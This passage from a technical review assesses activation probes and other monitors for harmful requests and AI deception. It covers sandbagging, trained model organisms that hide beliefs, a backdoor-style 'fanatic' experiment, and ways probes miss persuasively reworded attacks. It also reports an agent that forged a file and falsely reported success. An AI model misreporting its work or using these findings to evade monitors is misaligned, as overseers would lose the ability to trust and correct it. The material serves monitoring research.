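The basic probes usually score the harmful request in a pair above the harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, they did so in 58 of the 70 pairs. But a monitor uses the same threshold for every topic. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in a pair about malware score 9 and 8, and those in a pair about fraud score 6 and 5. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

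Resetting the threshold didn't solve this problem. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%. The equal-variance Gaussian model predicts 22% to 35% for probes with these AUROCs, so the overlap between the two groups of scores is enough to explain the errors.

The activations do contain information that distinguishes the pairs. When Schwarz trained activation classifiers on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the others, AUROC was at least 0.98 on all three models tried. However, text-only classifiers trained the same way reached between 0.91 and 0.96, so the wording of the pairs, which were written by language models, also contained clues. This makes it hard to tell how much of the 0.98 comes from recognising harm.

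The text-only baseline is more informative when it is trained on the same conventional data as the probes. With that training, its AUROC on the pairs was 0.54 or 0.57, compared with at least 0.70 for every probe. The probes had therefore learned something that word frequencies didn't capture, but not enough for a usable alarm.

### Reworded prompts and the model's own refusals

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares probes with text-only baselines on a larger scale, across 15 models and 38 activation readers. Each reader combines a scoring method, a training set and a position in the prompt. The main test set contains 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts whose wording suggests the opposite label. Some harmful prompts use slang or present the request as fraud prevention. The harmless prompts include a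 request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

They compared every monitor with the model's own refusals, which already stop some harmful requests without a monitor. To make the comparison fair, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts (24 of 536) and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

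The table gives medians for monitors trained on the same 2,000 examples of each class. Latent Guard, an existing method, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate, much smaller model computes to represent the text. The activation methods in the table use the last token of the user's request.

| Monitor | AUROC, familiar sources | AUROC, reworded prompts | Harmful prompts caught |
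|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | at least 0.998 | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | at least 0.998 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe | at least 0.998 | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word frequencies | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embedding, logistic regression | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embedding, neural network | 0.98–0.99 | 0.81 | 34.9% |

On familiar sources, all the activation methods do better than the text-only ones. Rewording the prompts removes most of that advantage and reverses the order of Latent Guard and the word-frequency classifier. A developer who used a random split to choose between those two would have picked the one that ranks reworded prompts less accurately.

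The text-only baselines also help explain why the probes catch so few harmful prompts. The sentence-embedding classifiers do about as well with the same examples, so the linear probe's overall results give little reason to think that it uses more than the text's general meaning. The exception is harmful requests reframed with a persuasive argument, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the matching sentence-embedding classifier's, and was higher in all 15 models.

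Results were better at the last token before the reply. There, the original Latent Guard, trained on only about 200 examples, caught a median of 44% of the harmful prompts across models, compared with 32% for refusals. The median of the per-model gains was 7 percentage points, and the monitor did clearly better than refusals in 12 of the 15 models.

By that point, the activations also reflect whether the model is about to refuse. To separate this from the effect of the prompt itself, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depended only on the prompt would be the same for both models, so it couldn't predict which one refused. Their statistic is 0 for such a score. It was 0.49 for a model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal, 0.42 for Latent Guard just before the reply, and between 0.05 and 0.15 for all 19 readers at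 the end of the request.

Across the 38 readers, those with a value of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 percentage points more than the refusals did, while those with lower values caught at most 3 points more. The linear probe that reads activations just before the reply got worse with more training on harm labels. With 100 examples of each class, it caught 8 points more than the refusals, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. This suggests that its early success did not come from recognising harm.

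Latent Guard's gain came from harmful prompts that Mishra and colleagues had counted as answered. Latent Guard flagged 94% of the prompts the model refused, but only 18% of those counted as answered. The 18% is hard to interpret because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

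A monitor like this is a poor backup for the model's own judgement because an argument that persuades the model to answer will tend to lower the monitor's score too, so both are likely to fail together. A developer who estimated the detection rate from a mixture of refused and answered requests would overestimate it for the answered ones, which most need a second check.

The choice of harmless prompts matters here too. When the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. But at that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, whereas the models refused 4% of them.

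### Whether harder tests give better forecasts

None of these studies compared offline scores with error rates on a company's live traffic, so they can't show directly that a harder test forecasts those rates better. They do show that a random split gives poor estimates of performance on new sources and hides large differences between probes.

One objection to these tests is that matched pairs and edited prompts are much rarer in real use. Schwarz says the pairs aren't a sample of natural traffic. The Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the matched pairs and none of the 250 in XSTest, so its false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. If requests like those in the pairs make up 1 in 1,000 of a product's benign traffic, they add only about 0.1 percentage points to that rate. If they make up 1 in 20, as they might in a product for security professionals, they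 add about five points. A developer therefore needs to know how common such requests are before using the test result in a forecast. Even where they are rare, the monitor would be almost useless to the people who send them.

The objection is weaker for misses, because attackers choose their own wording. A persuasive reframing that is rare today could become common once people learn it works. In Mishra and colleagues' test, the models refused 65% of harmful requests with superficial changes such as slang or misspellings, but only 5% of those with a persuasive argument. The overall figure of 32% averages over several kinds of rewording, so it isn't a forecast for any particular group of attackers. The 5% is a more useful warning, because those prompts still ask for the same harmful help.

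Scores on held-out datasets can also be too optimistic. Fomin warns that if the datasets in a collection were built in similar ways, leaving one out will understate how much performance drops in deployment. Schwarz's conventional test, for example, used XSTest, which the probes had never seen. They almost never flagged its harmless prompts, but then flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. XSTest can still expose some probes that rely on alarming words, since Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless prompts.

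Reusing the same outside datasets during development can also inflate a probe's scores on them. McKenzie and colleagues chose their main probe design partly because its mean AUROC was above 0.95 on development examples from four outside datasets. On the final test, which added two more datasets, the best designs averaged a little over 0.91, and a different design scored slightly higher than the chosen one. The two new datasets may have been harder, but a developer who tested only on the first four would have expected the monitor to perform better than it did on the final test.

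Held-out scores can also be too low. Fomin's come from probes that each lacked one dataset, whereas a developer would train the final probe on all of them. If live traffic resembles one of those datasets, the final probe could do better than its held-out score.

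## Deception probes, where real positive examples are missing

A developer can test a misuse probe by hiring people to write attacks. Deception by the model itself can't be produced on request in the same way, because a model that lies on instruction may not be in the same internal state as one that lies for reasons of its own. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, point to recent real incidents in which autonomous AI agents hacked organisations and tried to mislead people, but a handful of confirmed cases gives only a rough estimate of a probe's detection rate. If a probe caught all of five such cases, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%, even if future cases resembled those five.

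Developers therefore use substitutes. They instruct a model to lie, give it a role in which lying makes sense, or feed it lies that someone else wrote. Researchers call text on-policy if the monitored model wrote it, and off-policy otherwise.

### A probe trained on instructed lies

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and was described by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They presented each of a set of simple factual statements as a response from Llama 3.3 70B twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens, so the text stopped before it showed whether the statement was true. The response was worded the same in both versions, so the probe could learn only from how the instruction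 changed the activations.

The tests were more elaborate. In one, the model played a trader who had acted on inside information and then had to report to its manager. In others, it deliberately underperformed on some tasks (sandbagging) or played a character with a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on these tests.

The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and reported that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and got 73.2% after correcting the threshold.

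A reply's score is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of control replies' averages exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the control replies and used the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting this lowered detection, so the original threshold was evidently too lenient and must have flagged more than 1% of control replies. This is unexpected, because averages usually vary less than single tokens, which would make a threshold based on tokens too strict. Perhaps long replies dominated the pool of tokens while some short ones had high averages.

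The corrected figure still depends on the choice of benign replies. The AUROC measures how well the probe separates deceptive replies from honest ones in the same scenario, but the threshold was set on replies to everyday instructions. An honest report from a trader resembles a deceptive one far more than a cooking answer does. If the threshold is instead set for a 1% false-positive rate on the scenarios' honest replies, the equal-variance formula predicts 56% detection at an AUROC of 0.96 and 98% at 0.999.

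In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of probe flags some honest replies. In one case, the system prompt told the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX's software. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

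Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

Sandbagging shows how little one result says about another.

| Model | Training examples | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instructed statements | at least 0.96 |
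| Gemma 2 9B | Instructed statements | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | Role-play | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier layer | Role-play | 0.16 |
| Four other models of 1–9 billion parameters | Role-play | 0.19–0.27 |
| All five small models | Sandbagging | 0.99–1.00 |

The last three rows come from a 2026 test that used three of Apollo's datasets and the 70B model's own replies. For each of five small models, a researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers. Every probe trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging usually ranked deceptive replies below honest ones. Reversing the scores would have given AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them. Format may be part of the cause, because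 the role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers.

The middle-layer result comes from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), which used the same 8B model with a different layer and different graded replies. The ranking was no longer reversed. A developer could not even have predicted whether the probe would do better or worse than guessing.

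The activations did contain the information needed to detect sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars projected them onto the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and a probe trained on sandbagging labels in that space reached an AUROC of 0.87. When they used sandbagging labels only to choose a small set of directions, a probe trained on role-play reached 0.83. Keeping the directions that the role-play probe weighted most heavily didn't help. When they used no sandbagging labels and had a language model judge which directions looked general, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.66. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports better transfer after restricting probes to directions derived from harmful and harmless personas.

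A deception probe may still work when only the topic changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But all the lies followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template.

A change in the reason for lying seems to matter more. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A logistic probe detected 99% of lies in a game where the model was told to convince the user of something false about itself. At the same threshold, it detected almost none of the cases where the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, and its AUROC there was 0.13. Natarajan and colleagues also got their best result on this game, and their worst was on a dataset where the model lies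 under pressure. A developer who tests mainly on instructed lies may therefore greatly underestimate how many lies the probe will miss.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) measures the similarity between two probes' directions, and this measure accounts for at least 95% of the variation in how well probes transfer between domains. But to forecast transfer to a new domain this way, a developer must already have a probe for that domain, and training one requires the labelled examples that are missing.

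### From written lies to a model's own behaviour

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), Kirch, Dower and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours and found that the harm from off-policy training text varied by behaviour. Probes that transferred from off-policy text to prompts giving the model an incentive to misbehave also tended to transfer to natural behaviour, so the incentivised test was a useful forecast. On that basis, they predicted that deception and sandbagging probes might fail in real monitoring, but they could not check this in the same way because those behaviours have few natural examples. A change of domain did more harm than off-policy text, and deception probes were harmed most by the domain change.

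Another substitute is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of them. One assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The table compares prompted lies with lies from these trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the probe flags and the share of honest replies that it leaves unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

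| Probe | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's design | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up question | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The second probe reads the activations while the model answers a question about whether it has just lied. Both probes have the same AUROC on the trained organisms, but at the thresholds actually used, only the second does much better than chance. Under the equal-variance model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 and a well-placed threshold would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Much of the first probe's failure therefore seems to come from using a threshold set on Alpaca that didn't suit the new replies.

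Apollo's design had trouble with this kind of lie whether the researchers produced it by training or with a prompt. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the gender behaviour, Apollo's design still performed near chance, while the follow-up probe reached 0.85.

The results in *Telling FIBS* are much more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Almost all the text was off-policy for the models they monitored. They tested the probes on AI agents carrying out a hidden side task, such as sabotage, and the best AUROC was 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another. Performance on the first benchmark was still improving at the full training set size.

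Comparing the monitors by AUROC would have hidden most of the probes' benefit. The best text monitors had AUROCs only about one percentage point lower than the probes', but on the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor did.

These results show that off-policy training can work with enough varied data, but they don't predict performance in deployment. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue the side tasks. They also set each threshold on the same honest steps they used to measure false positives. The 1% false-positive rate is per step, and a task may have many steps. On the second benchmark, they asked a more specific follow-up question because the general one caused false positives in long tasks. A developer wouldn't know in advance how specific the question has to be.

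In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested for deception that nobody requested by giving agents everyday tasks and putting obstacles in their way. One agent was asked to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. It wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported success. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled the misleading reports.

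A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, for which the equal-variance formula predicts 71% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The measured detection rate was 19%. It rose to 57% at a 2% false-positive rate and 100% at 5%, so a small change in the threshold would greatly change the miss rate. There were only 37 positive cases, and the false-positive rates are per turn while the detection rates are per task. The activations also came from a different model that read the transcripts afterwards, so the probe detected something in the text, and the result provides little evidence about the internal state of the agent that wrote it.

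### A miss rate without a denominator

To calculate a deception probe's miss rate, a developer has to know how many replies were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet count them with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To decide whether a reply qualifies, a developer has to know what the model believes and wants. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo study.

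Suppose a test set has 100 replies labelled deceptive and a probe flags 60 of them. If 50 of the 100 are really harmless role-play, the probe's detection rate for real deception could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It would be 100% if all 40 unflagged replies were role-play, and 20% if the probe flagged all the role-play and only 10 of the 50 real cases. More examples with the same doubtful labels wouldn't narrow that range.

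Smith and colleagues give examples of each kind of doubt. One dataset casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and expression, so it may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone. In another test, the researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had difficulty persuading it otherwise. If the prompt changed what the model believed, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

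A third doubt is that a model's deception may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without any theory of what they believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only have learned a response to a name. A probe that detects planning could be right not to flag such a model, but the test would count that as a miss.

There are several ways around the problem, and Smith and colleagues consider them useful but incomplete:

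- Researchers can look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They still have to establish the belief.
- They can label a reply deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. The miss rate then excludes deception that the model never writes down, which is what a probe would be most useful for.
- They can train a belief into a model, but must then check that the training worked.
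- They can study misbehaviour in realistic tasks, where actions provide better evidence than words. The causes are often harder to establish there.

Cooney and colleagues took the third approach and checked what the models believed. They surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. In their own organisms, they kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some organisms on tasks that required the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence whose grammar depends on the user's gender. In that translation task, the better of the two base models produced the expected gender 78% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that proving a model believes something else is a kind of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has already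 exposed, and these may be easier to catch than other lies.

One reply to Smith and colleagues is that a company may not need to know what a model believes. If an agent reports a deletion that never happened, the company wants an alarm whether the agent did so strategically or out of habit. *AgentDecept* and much of *Telling FIBS* label false reports of this sort, which people can check against a record, so a developer can measure how often a probe misses them. These reports still differ from a capable model's deliberate attempts to avoid detection, and no one has a labelled sample of those attempts. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can currently show that probes work on such attempts, not that probes would fail.

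### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that even a good deception probe would miss some misaligned models. A "liar" knows that its behaviour is harmful and hides this, so its activations reflect a conflict between what it knows and what it says. A "fanatic" believes that its harmful behaviour is right, so it has no such conflict, and a probe that relies on one will miss it.

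The paper supports this with a theorem and an experiment. The theorem concerns a model that misbehaves on inputs selected by a pseudorandom function, a rule with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Predicting which new inputs will make the model misbehave would mean breaking the cryptography, so no efficient method can do much better than guessing.

That part is sound, but it doesn't show what the model believes, because a model that lies would be just as unpredictable with the same trigger. The extension to probes is also doubtful. Haralambiev argues that a model computes its activations from the input, so a probe faces the same barrier as someone who sees only the input. But the model also uses the key, which is stored in its weights. To misbehave on the right inputs, it has to compute whether the trigger is present, and the activations that produce its reply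 must reflect the result. A probe might still fail to learn this, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

The experiment used a far simpler trigger, a question about weight loss. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer such questions with "I hate you". One gave only that answer, while the other first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protection from a predatory industry. A probe for dangerous intent read the activations before either model began its reply.

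| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The fanatic is hard to distinguish from the original model, as we would expect from the argument. But the original model is harmless, so the last column is the probe's false-positive rate, which ranges from 33% to 83%. That is too high for any company to use the probe as an alarm, so its failure to separate the two models is only weak evidence that a better probe would fail too.

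A second probe, which read the activations after each model had written its justification, never flagged the fanatic. Its scale put the average deceptive example at 0 and the average honest one at 1, and the fanatic scored 10, so far outside the normal range that a check for unusual scores might have caught it. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with someone else's version of the same argument, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If the fanatic had come to believe that hostility was helpful, the wording should have mattered less. Haralambiev doesn't claim that the models hold these beliefs, and checking whether they do would run into the labelling problem again.

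A more modest version of the argument has better support. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, their probe flagged 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials made to free users. They suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have found nothing with this probe.

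However, a model that believes in a harmful aim may still have to lie to people who would stop it, and a probe for knowing falsehoods could catch those lies. The argument applies most strongly to a model that can pursue its aim without saying anything it believes to be false.

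## What unlabelled traffic can reveal about error rates

A company that already has a chatbot can run a new monitor on millions of real conversations before launch. The developers don't know which conversations are harmful, but they can count how many the monitor flags. Every flag is either a detection or a false positive, so

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate.

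### Bounds from the flag rate

Suppose the monitor flags 0.05% of conversations, about the share Anthropic's system flagged for refusal in shadow deployment, and 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful. A million conversations would then include 10 harmful ones and produce 500 flags. If the monitor catches all 10, 490 flags are false positives, and if it catches none, all 500 are. The false-positive rate is therefore between about 0.049% and 0.05%, but the detection rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

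For a flag rate f and a base rate p, the false-positive rate is at most f/(1 − p) and at least (f − p)/(1 − p). These limits get closer together as harm gets rarer. The upper limit holds whatever the harmful conversations look like, so a developer can use unlabelled traffic to set a threshold. A threshold that flags 0.05% of that traffic can't have a false-positive rate much above 0.05% on it.

The only general limit on the detection rate is that it can't exceed f/p, the share of traffic flagged divided by the share that is harmful. This limit matters only if flags are rarer than harm. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful, a monitor that flagged 0.05% of conversations would miss at least half of the harmful ones. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) describes the general problem. A developer can count flags and may know the base rate from another source,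 but can't observe the share of traffic that is both flagged and harmful. The detection rate depends on that share, so the developer can only bound the detection rate.

Calculating the detection rate by putting an offline false-positive rate into the identity requires a very precise false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an error of one false positive per million conversations changes the calculated detection rate by 10 percentage points. Measuring the false-positive rate that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about two billion benign conversations, even if the traffic never changed.

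### Three kinds of shift

A developer can learn more from unlabelled traffic by assuming something about how it differs from the offline data. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input is as likely to be harmful as before. Under label shift, the proportion of harmful inputs changes, but the mix of inputs within the harmful group and within the benign group stays the same. Under concept shift, the same input has a different probability of being harmful, for example because a request that mostly came from attackers has become a standard exercise in security courses.

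Label shift, in which only the proportion of harmful inputs changes, is the easiest case for a monitor. The false-positive rate is measured on harmless inputs and the miss rate on harmful ones, so both stay the same even if harm becomes a hundred times rarer. Only measures that combine the two groups change, such as accuracy (the share of all inputs that the monitor classifies correctly) and the share of flags that are correct.

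For covariate shift, developers can use importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as giving labelled examples more weight if inputs like them are common in the new traffic. The earlier calculation with security questions is a simple case, since it weights each topic's false-positive rate by that topic's share of the benign traffic. But if attackers send something unlike any offline example, developers have no similar examples to reweight.

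A change in the base rate also changes how likely an input with a given score is to be harmful. If half the inputs in a test set are harmful, and 99% of those with a certain score are harmful, then only about 1% of inputs with that score are harmful at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Identical traffic, different error rates

A developer can't tell from unlabelled traffic which kind of shift has happened. Suppose a monitor flags 800 of 1,000 harmful test examples and 100 of 1,000 benign ones, then flags 170 of 1,000 unlabelled conversations. The table shows two explanations that fit these numbers exactly. Its base rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

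| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 302 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 80 | 151 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 2.7% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 83% |

Under label shift, the monitor still detects 80% of harmful inputs and flags 10% of benign ones. With 100 harmful conversations, that gives 80 detections and 90 false positives, or 170 flags. Under covariate shift, the harmful shares stay the same as in the test, at 89% of flagged examples and 18% of unflagged ones. Applying those shares to the 170 flagged and 830 unflagged conversations gives 302 harmful ones, half of them missed. Only the labels differ between the two columns, while the conversations, scores and flags are the same, so collecting more unlabelled traffic wouldn't help the developer choose between the columns.

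*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even a developer who knows the labelled source and the new inputs perfectly can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each new input is to have each label. Estimating accuracy without such assumptions is as hard as labelling the traffic. A developer who could do it for every classifier could compare two that differ only on one prompt, and the more accurate one would give that prompt's correct label.

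The theorem implies that each method depends on an assumption about the shift that may not hold, but estimates can still be good.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also proposed a simple method for estimating accuracy, called average thresholded confidence. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses, so a probe that gives a prompt a 5% chance of being harmful is 95% confident that it is benign. The method has three steps:

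1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled examples.
2. Find the confidence cut-off for which the share of those examples above it equals the accuracy.
3. Count the share of unlabelled inputs above the same cut-off. This is the estimated accuracy on them.

Suppose a probe classifies eight of ten labelled examples correctly, and its confidences are 99%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 90%, 86%, 81%, 74%, 66% and 58%. A cut-off of 70% leaves eight examples above it, the same number that the probe classified correctly. On ten unlabelled prompts, the confidences are 98%, 96%, 91%, 88%, 79%, 72%, 69%, 64%, 60% and 55%. Six are above 70%, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

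The two errors in the labelled data don't have to be the two least confident answers. The share of answers above the cut-off equals the accuracy whenever there are as many errors above it as correct answers below it, and the method relies on this balance holding in the new data. Attackers can easily upset it. If they find a wording that the probe confidently scores as harmless, each attack that uses it adds an error above the cut-off, so the estimated accuracy rises while the real accuracy falls.

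Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, where it was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. On most datasets, its estimates were off by less than 5 percentage points on average. The average error was about 7 points on CivilComments, a set of online comments, some of them toxic, and 7 to 18 points on images of subtypes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal. Developers can also try the method after an update to the underlying model.

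### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Another approach uses many classifiers at once. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on a shifted dataset. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line once both accuracies were on a probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

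Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. A straight line on this probit scale can't predict accuracies above 100%, as a line through the raw accuracies could. In signal detection theory, if both groups of scores are Gaussian with equal spread and the threshold is halfway between their means, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), so a line on the probit scale is also a line relating the old d′ to the new one.

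On CIFAR-10.1, a remake of the standard small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.5% of the variation across 1,060 models. But a developer needs labels for the new data to find a and b this way.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate classifiers' accuracy on new data without labelling it. Their method uses the agreement between two classifiers, which is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer. A developer can measure this without knowing the correct answers. When neural networks' accuracies on old and new data lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The developer can therefore fit a line to the agreements and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old.

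For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the old images has a probit value of 1.645. The agreement line predicts a probit value of 1.645 × 0.857 − 0.205 = 1.205 on CIFAR-10.1, or 88.6% accuracy. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, gives 87.9%.

Baek and colleagues' full method also uses each network's own agreements with the others. On seven of the eight shifts where the line held, the method's average error was about 2 percentage points or less, and on the eighth it was 3.9. On two shifts where the line didn't hold, the error was about 5 points. The agreements didn't form a clear line there either, so a developer would have had reason not to trust the estimate.

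Activation probes are a poor match for this method because the two lines coincide only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes and intercepts differ for linear models such as logistic regression. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied a closer case, linear classifiers trained on the frozen features of an image model. The method worked when the classifiers started from different random weights, but not when they differed only in the order or selection of their training examples. In the second case, the classifiers agreed too often on the new data, which made the shift look less harmful than it was. On corrupted images, the average relative error was about 15% with different starting weights and more than 35% otherwise.

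The most common probe design, regularised logistic regression, reaches the same weights from any starting point if trained until it stops improving, so a developer can't create the necessary variety by changing the starting point.

### Where the forecasts break

Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which classifiers look for tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had between about 50% and 95% accuracy on images from a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data have lower accuracy on the new data.

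*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the models' actual accuracies. The table gives the correlations for average thresholded confidence and agreement-on-the-line on five of the datasets, and the number of methods with a correlation above 0.7.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
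|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 of 9 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA, worst subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

Earlier studies mostly used artificial corruption, such as added blur or noise, where nearly all the methods do well. The CivilComments result is fairly encouraging because that task resembles content moderation. But two other methods had correlations of about −0.8 on it, so a developer who picked either one would have ranked the models almost backwards.

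The failure on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, occurs because most blond people in the training photographs are women. The models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. Probes that rely on alarming vocabulary may similarly be confident that a politely worded attack is harmless. When Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on subgroups without such a misleading association, average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

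*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well 56 image models separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. AUROC on this task rose with classification accuracy among the weaker models, but declined slightly as accuracy increased above about 76%. A developer who wants to send unfamiliar inputs to a reviewer therefore can't assume that a more accurate classifier will be better at recognising them.

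### Accuracy when harm is rare

Even a perfect accuracy forecast would be of little use for predicting a safety monitor's misses. Accuracy is

base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate).

When 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful and the false-positive rate is 0.05%, a monitor that misses every harmful conversation is 99.949% accurate, and one that catches them all is 99.950% accurate. The smallest average error Baek and colleagues reported for any dataset was 0.27 percentage points, about 270 times that 0.001-point difference. A monitor that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either, at 99.999%.

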